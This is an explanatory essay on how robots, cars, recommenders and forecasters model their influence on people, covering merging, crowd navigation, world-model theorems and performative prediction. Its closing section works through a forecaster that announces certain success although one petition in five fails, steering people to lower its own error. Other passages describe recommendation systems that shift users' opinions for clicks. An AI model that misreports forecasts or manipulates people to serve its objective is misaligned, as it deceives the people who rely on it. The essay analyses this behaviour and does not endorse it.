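# Modelling one's own influence: how autonomous agents should represent human responses

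## What does it mean for an agent to model its influence on people?

An autonomous agent is an artificial system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue an objective. Self-driving cars, household robots, recommendation systems and assistants built on language models are examples. Most of them work among people, and their behaviour changes what those people do. A driver brakes when a self-driving car edges into her lane. A reader sees several political posts in his feed, clicks on more of them, and may end up with different opinions. *Influence* here means any change in what a person does, believes or wants that an agent's behaviour causes, whether or not anyone intended it.

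To act sensibly around people, an agent needs a way to predict their behaviour, which researchers call a human model. These models differ in how much they account for the agent's own influence on people. Some predict the same behaviour whatever the agent does next, while others make a different prediction for each action the agent might take. An agent whose model leaves out its influence can misjudge its options, but including that influence gives the agent a way to steer people, whether this helps or harms them.

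### States, actions and rewards

In planning research, the *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this includes the lane boundaries and the position, speed and heading of each nearby vehicle. An *action* is something the agent can do at a given moment, such as steering or accelerating by a certain amount. A *policy* is a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and returns an action. The designers define a *reward*, a number that scores how well things are going. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over its *planning horizon*, the period over which it adds up the reward. A merging car may plan over a few seconds, while a robot that meets the same person every day could plan over hundreds of meetings.

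When a person is present, the next state depends on both parties. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes two cars on a road with an equation of this form:

s′ = f(s, a, h)

Here s is the present state, a is the agent's action, h is the person's action and s′ is the state a moment later. The agent chooses a but does not directly control h, which also affects the agent's reward. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) treats the interaction as a two-player game in which each player may not know the other's reward function. Solving this game exactly is computationally intractable, and Dragan doubts that people behave as the solution would predict. Designers therefore approximate the solution by using a model of the person to predict h.

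Many planners of this kind compute the best sequence of actions over the horizon, carry out only the first one, observe the new state and then plan again. Errors in a crude human model matter less under this scheme because each new forecast starts from what the person actually did. However, replanning doesn't correct errors about an option that the planner rejects every time.

### Having influence, representing it and using it

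Discussions of influence often run together three things: having it, representing it, and choosing actions for its sake.

An agent *has* influence whenever its behaviour changes a person. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that a car's actions affect other drivers whether or not its software takes the effect into account. The same holds for systems without a body. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommendation system whose designers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The system's own predictions and behaviour can change its users, which the paper calls auto-induced distributional shift, even if no part of the system tracks the change.

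An agent *represents* its influence on a person when its forecast of what the person will do depends on the action it is considering. We can test this by holding the situation fixed, swapping one candidate action for another, and checking whether the forecast changes. A car fails this test if it predicts that the driver behind will keep a steady 50 km/h whichever manoeuvre it considers, even if its past manoeuvres have startled drivers.

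Choosing an action *for the sake of* influence is a further step. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates a test for this from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. An agent acts for the sake of an effect on a person if some other policy would serve it just as well were that effect certain to happen anyway. Suppose a car noses towards a gap so that the driver behind slows down. If that driver were certain to slow down anyway, the car could just hold its line until the gap opened, so it acted for the influence. Now suppose a car moves over because its lane is ending, and the driver behind slows down in surprise. The car would still have to move over even if the slowdown were guaranteed, so the slowdown was a side effect.

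*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) puts a related idea in causal terms. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable when it can affect its reward through that variable. In the paper's example, a system shows a user political or apolitical posts, the posts affect the user's opinion, and post and opinion together affect the number of clicks. To find out whether opinion is a means to clicks, one asks how many clicks the system's usual post would get from a user whose opinion a different post had shaped. If that number differs from the usual one, the system's choice of post affects its reward partly through the user's opinion.

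Real systems can show one of these properties without another. In work described by the Stanford AI Lab, Xie and colleagues trained a robot to play air hockey against a second robot, which always aimed away from the spot where the learner had last blocked. The learner therefore influenced each next shot, and it learned to predict that shot from the previous round. In one version, training counted only the reward within a single round. That robot anticipated the shots but did not try to shape them, and its opponent used its three targets equally often. In the full version, training counted reward across successive rounds. Blocks on the left earned a bonus, and this robot drew 41% of the shots to the left. Both versions predicted the opponent in the same way, so the difference came from how many rounds of reward training counted. Xie and colleagues had meant to try the steering version on people,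 but the learned policy was too brittle, so the experiment does not show that such a robot can steer a human player.

On some definitions, an agent can also use its influence without representing it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, count an agent as changing something intentionally if it has an incentive to change it and does change it, whatever its inner workings. By that definition, a recommendation system trained by trial and error could intentionally change its users by choosing posts that earn it reward only because of that change, even if no part of the system predicts anyone's opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also warn that an agent with no incentive to change a person's preferences may still change them systematically as a side effect. Removing the incentive therefore makes the agent safe only where such side effects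 are unlikely to do harm, and how to prove this for a given system remains an open problem.

An agent can use its influence without abusing it. Dragan describes a robot that hands a person a mug. People tend to take an object in whatever way is comfortable at the time, even if they must then change their grip to set it on a shelf. A robot that predicts this habit can hold out the mug so that the easy grip also works for the shelf. It chooses this action for its effect on the person, with the aim of minimising that person's discomfort. Manipulation requires something more, such as bypassing the person's judgement, though researchers disagree about exactly what.

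### A ladder of human models

In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) order three human models so that each takes more computing time than the last and supports better plans. The five below include two more that other researchers use, and each is shown with the forecast it might produce for a driver beside a merging car.

| Human model | What it assumes | Forecast for the other driver |
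|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | The person keeps the present speed and heading | Continues at 50 km/h |
| Plan-independent forecast | h depends on s, and the agent's plan makes no difference | Slows for the bend ahead, whatever the car does |
| Response model | h depends on s and a | Yields if the car noses in, closes up if it waits |
| Latent strategy | h depends on s and on a hidden disposition z, which the agent's actions shift | Drives more defensively after the car has cut in once |
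| Lasting change | The rules φ that govern how z shifts also change | Stops yielding after many merges and speeds up to block the car |

The simplest models are still in use. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) reports that on nuPlan, a benchmark that tests driving software in simulation, the strongest planners that reason about surrounding traffic use constant-velocity forecasts, which assume that other road users keep their current speed and direction whatever the planner does.

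A plan-independent forecast can still be sophisticated. Sripathy and colleagues use one in which the person pursues their own goals and plans around the robot, assuming that it will hold its speed. The forecast does not depend on what the robot actually does next. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), most existing driving systems plan around such a forecast, first predicting what other road users will do and then fitting their own path to the prediction. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that this kind of forecast relies on the hidden assumption that nobody will react to the car, and that making it more accurate does not fix the problem.

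A response model takes the agent's possible action as an input. One common version assumes that the person does whatever best serves their own goals, given the agent's plan, which turns the encounter into a leader-follower game. Sripathy and colleagues compared their three models in a simulated merge where the gap was too small for the car unless the neighbouring driver made room. Only the response model predicted that the driver would yield once the car began to angle in. Planning took about twice as long with the plan-independent forecast as with constant velocity, and about four times as long with the response model. The response model gave no advantage before or after the merge, so a car that could switch between models needed it only during the manoeuvre. The other driver was also simulated, so these figures do not measure how often real drivers yield.

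On the two upper rungs, people carry something over from one moment or meeting to the next. A latent strategy, z, is an unobserved summary of how a person is currently disposed to act. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a variable for whether a driver is aggressive or defensive. Other work has used z to represent a person's preferences or willingness to adapt. The agent estimates z from the person's behaviour and predicts how its own actions will change it.

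Even then, in the model, a person in a given condition always reacts to the same treatment in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues asked people to drive in simulation alongside a car that planned with a fixed response model, and participants gave way to it less at the end of 36 encounters than at the start. They therefore let the rules of reaction, φ, change as well. Recommendation systems may permanently change a person's tastes or political beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues call such things *delicate* when good changes are hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do damage.

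### A worked example: merging into traffic

An invented case shows how much can hang on a single rung. A car in slow traffic needs to change lanes. If it merges into a gap it gains 10. If it starts to merge and must abort, it loses 20. Waiting earns 0. When p is the probability that a gap opens for it, trying to merge is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

A car with a plan-independent forecast puts the probability p that the other driver yields at 0.1, whatever the car does. Trying to enter the lane is then worth −17, so the car waits. A second car has a response model, which predicts that the driver will yield with probability 0.8 if the car nudges into the lane. Trying is then worth +4, so this car nudges. Trying is better than waiting only if p is above 2/3. The two cars have the same payoffs and face the same driver, so they choose differently only because they model the driver differently.

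The first car's forecast that a gap will open one time in ten may well be accurate for a car that waits, but the first car wrongly applies it to a car that nudges too. Replanning does not correct this mistake, because the first car never nudges and so has no chance to observe how drivers respond to nudging.

A response model can also be wrong, and then it may do worse than the cruder forecast. If drivers yield with probability 0.6, each attempt loses 2 on average, and waiting would have been better. The same loss would develop gradually if drivers yielded eight times in ten at first but later, tired of being cut off, only six times in ten. A car with a fixed response model would keep predicting +4. The calculation also has no term for the other driver's hard braking or annoyance, so the +4 measures success at the car's own objective and not whether the merge was considerate.

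### A narrower definition of influence

Sagheb and colleagues define influence more narrowly than the broad sense given at the start. They compare a new robot policy with an initial robot policy and a baseline policy for the person. The new policy is influential if its expected total reward is higher than the initial policy's and the person follows a policy different from the baseline when interacting with it. They include the reward condition because, they argue, not every departure from a person's normal behaviour is meaningful. The reward condition also provides a quantity that a robot can optimise.

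By Sagheb and colleagues' account, the merging car should count as influencing the other driver, since its reward is 4 instead of 0 and she yields. Read strictly, though, the second condition is not met if she has always braked for cars that nose in, because a policy is a rule from observations to actions and hers has not changed. Sagheb and colleagues evidently mean a change in behaviour, since they count such cases as influence. They also describe influence as intentional change, but neither condition requires intent, so a robot would meet both if its reward rose for some unrelated reason while the person happened to change.

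The reward condition excludes much that matters to the person affected, including attempts at influence that backfire, helpful acts that reduce the robot's reward, and accidental harm. Suppose a delivery robot passes so close to an elderly pedestrian that she stops walking to the shops. The robot has changed her behaviour, but its reward is the same as it would have been at a safer distance, so an audit using this definition would record no influence.

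## Must a capable agent model how people respond to it?

A response model helped the merging car, but one case does not show that capable agents generally need one. Roboticists who work on crowds have argued that a robot without a response model will get stuck however well it predicts people. A 2025 theorem also supports this view, since it implies that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals already has a model of its surroundings. But some robots have learned to move among people by trial and error, without any component that predicts what people will do.

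### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a failure of robots in crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

Engineers first suspected that robots froze in crowds because their predictions were too uncertain. A simple predictor that expects each pedestrian to keep a constant speed becomes less sure the further it looks ahead, so the regions where people might be grow until they cover the floor. Some engineers responded with more detailed models of individual walkers. Others held the predicted uncertainty at a low value, reasoning that the robot would soon replan with new observations. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that neither approach addresses the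 cause, because a robot can freeze even when it knows every pedestrian's path exactly.

The argument starts from the cost that the planner minimises. Call the robot's path r, the path of pedestrian i fᵢ, and the observations so far z. The robot looks for the path r with the lowest expected cost:

J(r) = ∫ c(r, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df

Here c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions, and p is the forecast. The forecast is plan-independent because it depends on z but not on r.

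If the forecast is perfect, all of its weight falls on the true paths, and the integral reduces to the cost of r given pedestrian paths that are already fixed. Each extra pedestrian takes up floor space and frees none, so the cost of the best remaining path can only rise as the crowd grows, and at some density every path runs into somebody. Uncertainty makes this worse because it spreads each person's predicted position over more of the floor. Better forecasts of individuals may raise the density at which the robot freezes, but they cannot prevent it from freezing in a dense enough crowd.

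The calculation leaves out the room people would make for the robot. Suppose four people walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide, and each takes up 0.7 metres, including the space they keep from their neighbours. That leaves 0.2 metres, and the robot needs 0.5. If they closed up towards one wall and each took up only 0.6 metres, the gap would widen to 0.6 metres and the robot could pass. People do this for each other all the time. As with the merging car, the forecast is right only for a robot that keeps out of the way. In one of Trautman's trials, a robot that expected no such cooperation hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

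Trautman's remedy was to forecast the robot and the people together. His model starts with a separate forecast for each of them, including the robot, and multiplies these by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they would collide. Combinations of paths in which people and robot bend around each other therefore become more probable than those in which they collide. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path in it, and repeats this with new observations. If somebody does not make room, the observations gradually outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

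Trautman rejected the more direct alternative of forecasting people's paths conditional on the robot's. He thought this would assume that everyone gives way to whatever the robot does, and so produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot. His objection applies to models in which everyone always gives way, but not to response models in general, because his own joint forecast also gives a different forecast of the people for each path the robot might take. His approach differs in how the robot plans. Its path has to be part of a probable combination of its own and people's paths, so it does not pick its favourite path and count on people to adjust.

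### Trials in a crowded cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot with a tablet for a face and a sun hat had to cross 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza station and a soda fountain. The patrons followed no script, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot. The team completed 488 runs over about three months. They compared two versions of the joint model with human operators using a remote control, a simple reactive planner, and a noncooperative planner that forecast people's movements independently of the robot's. One version of the joint model gave each person a single known destination, and the other allowed for several.

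Trautman and Patel reproduce the safety counts in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63.5%). The joint model was unsafe in 25 of 89 runs (28.1%) with single destinations and in 21 of 108 runs (19.4%) with several.

These totals somewhat overstate the advantage, because the noncooperative planner met denser crowds. When the runs are grouped by crowd density, 58 of the noncooperative planner's 126 runs fall in the four densest bands, compared with only 21 of the better joint model's 108. If the joint model had faced the same mix of crowds as the noncooperative planner and kept its own failure rate in each band, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. That is half the noncooperative planner's rate, whereas the totals put it at less than a third. The advantage is still clear when the crowds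 are similar. In one band of medium density, the noncooperative planner was unsafe in 12 of 16 runs and the joint model in 2 of 13.

The advantage disappeared above 0.8 people per square metre, where patrons stood nearly shoulder to shoulder and all the planners consistently failed. A response model can find room that people are willing to make, but in a dense enough crowd they can't make any. The human operators did better than the planners at every density, so the joint model was far from the best possible. A tester also had to stay within a few metres of the robot for emergencies, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

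Later work on crowds largely accepted the diagnosis. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) describes coupling the forecast to the robot's plan as necessary for avoiding freezing. In the more cautious approach of *Frozone* (2020), the robot works out where it would be likely to freeze and steers around that zone. This lowered the rate of freezing, but according to the paper, the method cannot eliminate it without human cooperation. People may cooperate with a robot that is not programmed to expect it, but they often make room only once the robot has begun to move towards them, and a robot that predicts no cooperation has no reason to make that first move.

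### Why a general agent must encode a world model

The crowd argument concerns one kind of task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether any agent that can pursue many different goals must have learned a world model, which predicts how the environment will change after each possible action.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with some probability P. These probabilities never change, the agent can see the whole state, and every state is reachable from every other. A user gives the agent a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n is the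 largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The failure rate d compares the agent with the best possible one. At d = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n.

Theorem 1 states that for any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

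For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent that never does worse than the best possible one at goals of up to 51 steps, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate of P lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The bound tightens slowly as goals get longer, and reducing it to 0.01 takes goals of about 5,000 steps. With a failure rate of 0.5, the bound at 51 steps rises only to about 0.14.

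The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals and observes which it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a person steps aside when a robot edges forward in a doorway. We ask the robot to bring about one of two outcomes: over 50 attempts, the person steps aside at most k times, or more than k times. The robot must commit to one with its first action. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome, so we repeat the question for each value of k and note where its choice changes. If the person steps aside 80% of the time, the best choice is "more than k" up to k = 39 and "at most k" from k = 40. Dividing 40 by 50 gives the probability, 0.8, without our having to look inside the robot. An agent that sometimes fails may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less exact. Setting the goals over more attempts reduces this error.

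This method needs goals with several steps, and the bound in Theorem 1 is useless at n = 1 because it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore treated myopic agents, which optimise only the immediate result of their next action, in a second theorem. They proved that no procedure can extract an informative estimate of the transition probabilities even from a perfect myopic agent. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely. It would edge forward if that worked 60% of the time and waiting worked 10%, or if the figures were 90% and 50%, so we can infer from its choice only that edging forward is more likely to work.

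Theorem 2 does not show that myopic agents lack a world model or would gain nothing from one. It also covers only goals that an agent either reaches or misses. When a wrong move does more harm than a right one does good, as in a risky merge, even a single decision can depend on whether a probability is above a threshold.

Richens and colleagues had assumed that the agent sees everything and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. Extending the result to randomising agents rules out the possibility that an agent could get by with random choices instead of knowledge, but the guarantee is weaker. With d = 0, P = 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the error bound for a randomising agent is about 0.18 instead of 0.1. The theorem also requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent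 that tossed a coin at every either-or question would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while knowing nothing. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent only at a much smaller set of simpler goals, not at every goal of a given depth.

### From environments to people

Neither paper singles out people, who enter the theorems only as part of the environment. The step from one to the other is short on paper. Since the next state s′ = f(s, a, h) depends on the person's action h, the probability of reaching s′ is the total probability of all the responses that lead there:

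P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(h | s, a), summed over every h for which f(s, a, h) = s′.

The terms on the right make up a response model. An agent that knows the left-hand side for every action therefore knows how people respond to it, at least wherever different responses lead to different states. However, the theorems assume conditions that people often do not meet.

One condition is that the probabilities stay fixed. But people learn, and the drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' simulator gave way less often after dozens of encounters with the same car. We can try to restore the condition by making the person's current disposition part of the state. The agent cannot see that disposition directly, but the extension to partial observability helps with this. The theorems also require that every state be reachable from every other, so neither gives a guarantee when people change permanently. For example,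 once a pedestrian has found out that a robot always stops for her, the robot cannot return her to the state of not knowing it.

The range of goals also matters. An agent reveals how often someone steps aside only if it is good at goals that depend on whether they do. The theorem doesn't cover a vacuum cleaner that cleans every kind of floor well but has no goals involving people.

An agent may also fail to learn rare reactions. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred steps into the road when a car slows down. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and d = 0, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent could meet the standard while treating this reaction as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited horizons or imperfect performance need to learn only the more common transitions, but for an agent among people, some of the uncommon ones are accidents.

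The theorems also leave open what form the knowledge takes. They show that an outsider can reconstruct the model from the policy, but the agent need not contain a separate part that forecasts how people will respond, or consult any forecast when it acts. In robotics, engineers can test, correct or replace an explicit human model, whereas an implicit one may be spread through a network trained only to choose actions. Leaving the explicit model out of an AI system, as some have proposed, therefore does not ensure that the system lacks the knowledge.

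### Acting among people without an explicit model

Robotics and machine learning have long used *model-free* methods, which learn which actions work by trying them and never build a predictor of what will happen next. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) applies one to the freezing problem. Its policy takes a laser scan, the robot's own velocity and a nearby target, and returns a velocity command without forecasting what pedestrians will do. Fan and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods in simulated and real settings, and they credit the training with teaching the robot to coordinate with people. Other learned planners have done less well. Trautman and Patel describe a comparison in which one planner trained by reinforcement learning still froze, while another kept moving but collided too often for real-world use.

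*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the approaches directly in a driving simulator. A robot car started in the middle of three lanes, ahead of a simulated human driver. Trucks further on blocked the middle and right lanes. To do well, the robot had to get the driver to make space for it to merge into the left lane in front of them. Waiting for the driver to pass was safe but slow.

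One robot used a *theory of mind*, a set of assumptions about how another agent makes decisions. It assumed the driver was pursuing goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learned from data how much weight each goal carried. The "black-box" robots used a neural network to predict the driver's actions from the recent past and the robot's plan, with no assumptions about goals. Both kinds therefore had a response model, unlike the model-free robot. Swamy and colleagues first gave both kinds data from a driver alone on the road, which covered the basics of driving but included no reactions to another car.

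| Robot | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Drivers near a car moving at constant speed | Merged in front before it had any of this data, then improved |
| Black box, fixed data | The same | Kept letting the driver pass |
| Black box, own experience | Its own encounters with the driver | Kept letting the driver pass |
| Black box, ideal exploration | Its own encounters, plus examples of the best possible plan | Matched the theory-of-mind robot's reward with about ten times the data |
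| Model-free | Trial and error in the simulator | Used several orders of magnitude more data and scored far lower |

The third robot did not initially predict that the driver would slow down for it, so it never tried to merge in front. As a result, its experience never included a driver making room, and more of that experience did not help. An agent's response model can include the agent's own plan as an input and still learn that the plan makes no difference. The theory-of-mind robot did not have this problem because it assumed from the start that drivers avoid collisions and will therefore react to a car in front.

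Swamy and colleagues then tested what happens when the assumptions are wrong. They built eight altered drivers, including one with blind spots, one who panicked when a car came close behind and an aggressive one who tried to stay ahead of the robot. The theory-of-mind robot generally did better at first, and the black-box robot often caught up but did not overtake it. The theory-of-mind robot's success was partly luck. It merged because it wrongly expected the aggressive driver to slow down. A more accurate forecast would have led it to wait, which would have been better over the few steps it planned ahead but would have earned less reward over the whole drive.

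These findings give only limited support to the view that agents need explicit human models. Every driver was simulated, and the basic one matched the theory-of-mind robot's assumptions exactly. The model-free robot was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn how cars move, while the others were given that information and could plan with it. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to perform better in most settings once they have enough of the right data. The experiment does show how much a good assumption about people can reduce the data an agent needs.

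A robot can even seek influence without an explicit human model. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, had a robot and a person approach each other along a corridor, each with a private instruction to meet the other or to pass. They added a term to the robot's reward:

reward = r + φ · [H(a | own past) − H(a | own past, person's past)]

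Here r is the reward for the task, and H measures how uncertain the robot's next action a is. The difference in brackets, called transfer entropy, is large when the person's past moves help a lot in predicting what the robot will do next. The robot earns extra reward for being responsive when φ is positive, and for being unresponsive when φ is negative. Transfer entropy here measures the person's influence on the robot, but Jiang and colleagues expected the robot's responsiveness to affect the person too, because a robot that responds clearly is easier to understand.

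In simulation, two ordinary agents with the same instruction succeeded in 63.5% of rounds, and two responsive agents in 91.7%. Twenty-six people then played 100 rounds on a screen against each of three agents. By the last 20 rounds, they did best with the responsive agent, whether the instructions agreed or conflicted. Ten people also walked towards a physical robot, in 80 rounds with a responsive policy and 80 with an unresponsive one. They again did better with the responsive robot when the instructions agreed, but unlike on screen, they did somewhat better against the unresponsive one when the instructions conflicted. Jiang and colleagues suggest that walking speed, personal space and tiredness may have contributed. Although the policies changed how well people did, participants' ratings of the agents did not differ significantly in either study.

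Jiang and colleagues' robot learned by playing tens of thousands of rounds against a simulated partner, which they chose as a stand-in for a typical human. They describe the method as needing no model of the person, and the robot has no part that predicts what a person will do, but their choice of partner built their assumptions about people into its training.

### Which tasks need a response model

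A task calls for a response model only when people's reactions change which action is best. They do in a dense crowd or a tight merge, where the robot can get through only if somebody makes room.

In other tasks, people's reactions matter little. In the sparsest cafeteria crowds, neither the noncooperative planner nor the better joint model had any unsafe runs. Even when people do react, a poor forecast can still lead to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues first tried a task in which the robot approached a driver from behind to make them change lanes. They dropped it because most wrong predictions also had the driver leaving the lane, so the robot could choose correctly even with a poor forecast.

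The theorems suggest that an agent pursuing many long-term goals involving people will have some knowledge of how they respond, even if nobody designs it in, as long as people behave consistently enough. Whether to make that knowledge explicit depends mostly on data and oversight. A model-free robot needs a great deal of practice and makes many mistakes along the way, so it would be too dangerous to let a car learn to merge this way among real drivers. Developers therefore let such robots practise on simulated people, and someone has to decide how the simulated people react.

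## What happens when a system leaves its own influence out?

The simplest agent to study here is a forecaster, whose only action is to announce a prediction. It influences people whenever they act on that prediction. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If a navigation app predicts that a quiet road will be the fastest way home from a concert, so many drivers may take it that it jams. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions performative because they change the outcome they are about. Standard machine learning leaves this effect out by assuming that the data a model receives after deployment will be like its training data, whatever it predicts.

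### Can a published forecast still come true?

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can lead people to act in ways that falsify it. Herbert Simon, writing about election predictions, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, both disagreed in 1954. They proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct.

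The proofs use fixed-point theorems, but the simplest case needs only a little algebra. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability q that a candidate will win, and its readers' reactions make the true probability f(q). The forecast is correct if f(q) = q, which makes q a fixed point of f. Because f(q) is a probability, it is at least q when q = 0 and at most q when q = 1. If f has no jumps, f(q) must therefore equal q for some q from 0 to 1.

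Real reactions sometimes jump. School counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances are below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in a forecast can make a large difference to a student. In Perdomo's example, the true probability is q + 0.01 when the forecast q is at most 0.5 and q − 0.01 when it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A correct forecast may not exist for other reasons too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless a public prediction draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

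### Retraining on data the forecaster has changed

The 1954 proofs showed that correct forecasts exist but not how to find them. Perdomo and colleagues approached this problem with a *distribution map*, written D(θ). θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. Ordinary learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. A forecaster that knew the whole map would have a complete response model, but its designers usually see only the data from models they have deployed.

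An invented example shows what happens next. A website publishes the probability q that a local petition will reach its target. People are readier to sign a petition that they expect to succeed, so the true probability is

p = 0.3 + 0.5q.

If nobody reads the forecast, a petition succeeds with probability 0.3. The designers train their forecaster on petitions from before the website existed, so its first forecast is 0.3. Once people read that forecast, 45% of petitions succeed. The designers assume that times have changed and retrain the forecaster on the new data. Its forecast is now 0.45, and 52.5% succeed. The next forecasts are 0.525 and 0.5625, and the remaining distance to 0.6 halves each time. When the forecast is 0.6, the true probability is also 0.6, so further retraining changes nothing.

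Perdomo and colleagues call a model in this position *performatively stable*. Write ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss, the penalty for the model's error on a piece of data Z. A model θ* is stable if

θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*).

No other model would do better than the petition forecaster on the data that its forecasts produce, and it reached this point without representing its own influence. It is also *calibrated*, since petitions to which it gives a 60% chance succeed 60% of the time. An auditor who compared its forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the forecasts have doubled the success rate.

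In medicine, leaving out a model's influence can hide fatal mistakes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. Retraining the model on such cases would confirm the mistake.

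Retraining does not always converge. If a forecast of q made the true probability 1 − q, a forecaster that started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 for ever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl) and the data change little enough as the model changes. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining may not converge.

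Perdomo later showed that forecasters can reach calibration even when people's reactions jump, provided that forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the information on which the forecasts are based. One suitable method records its past errors and, for each new case, searches for a forecast at which the errors in similar cases, weighted by similarity, cancel out. The final forecaster picks at random among the rules the method used along the way. In the example with the jump at 0.5, it could mix 0.5 with a number just above it, so that the errors in the two directions cancel. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times smaller. The method never estimates how people respond, so calibration is not evidence that a system has modelled its influence.

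### Minimising error by steering people

Suppose the website replaces its forecaster with one that knows the formula p = 0.3 + 0.5q and chooses q to minimise its expected squared error. The error is (1 − q)² if the petition succeeds and q² if it fails, which gives an average of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the petition is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth. Substituting the formula for p reduces the expression to 0.30 − 0.1q. The error falls as q rises, so a forecast of 1.0 gives the lowest error.

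| Forecaster | Announces | True probability | Unpredictability | Miscalibration | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once on old data | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| Retrained until stable | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Accounts for its influence | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The third forecaster predicts certain success even though one petition in five will still fail. This exaggeration makes people's behaviour easier to predict, which reduces the forecaster's error by more than the miscalibration adds. The retrained forecaster also influenced people, but only as a by-product of fitting the latest data, whereas the third does so because it lowers its error.

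Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it minimises

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

They call this quantity the *performative risk*. Unlike in the definition of stability, θ appears in both places, so each candidate model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. The two standards can lead to very different models, as they do here, but the difference shrinks as influence weakens. If the true probability were 0.48 + 0.2q, the stable forecast would still be 0.6, and the optimal one would be about 0.633.

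Squared error is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster with no influence on the outcome does best by reporting the probability it believes. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that this guarantee fails when the forecaster affects the outcome. A reader's comment on the essay explains, as the table does, that such a forecaster gains both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, and that a proper scoring rule balances only the first incentive.

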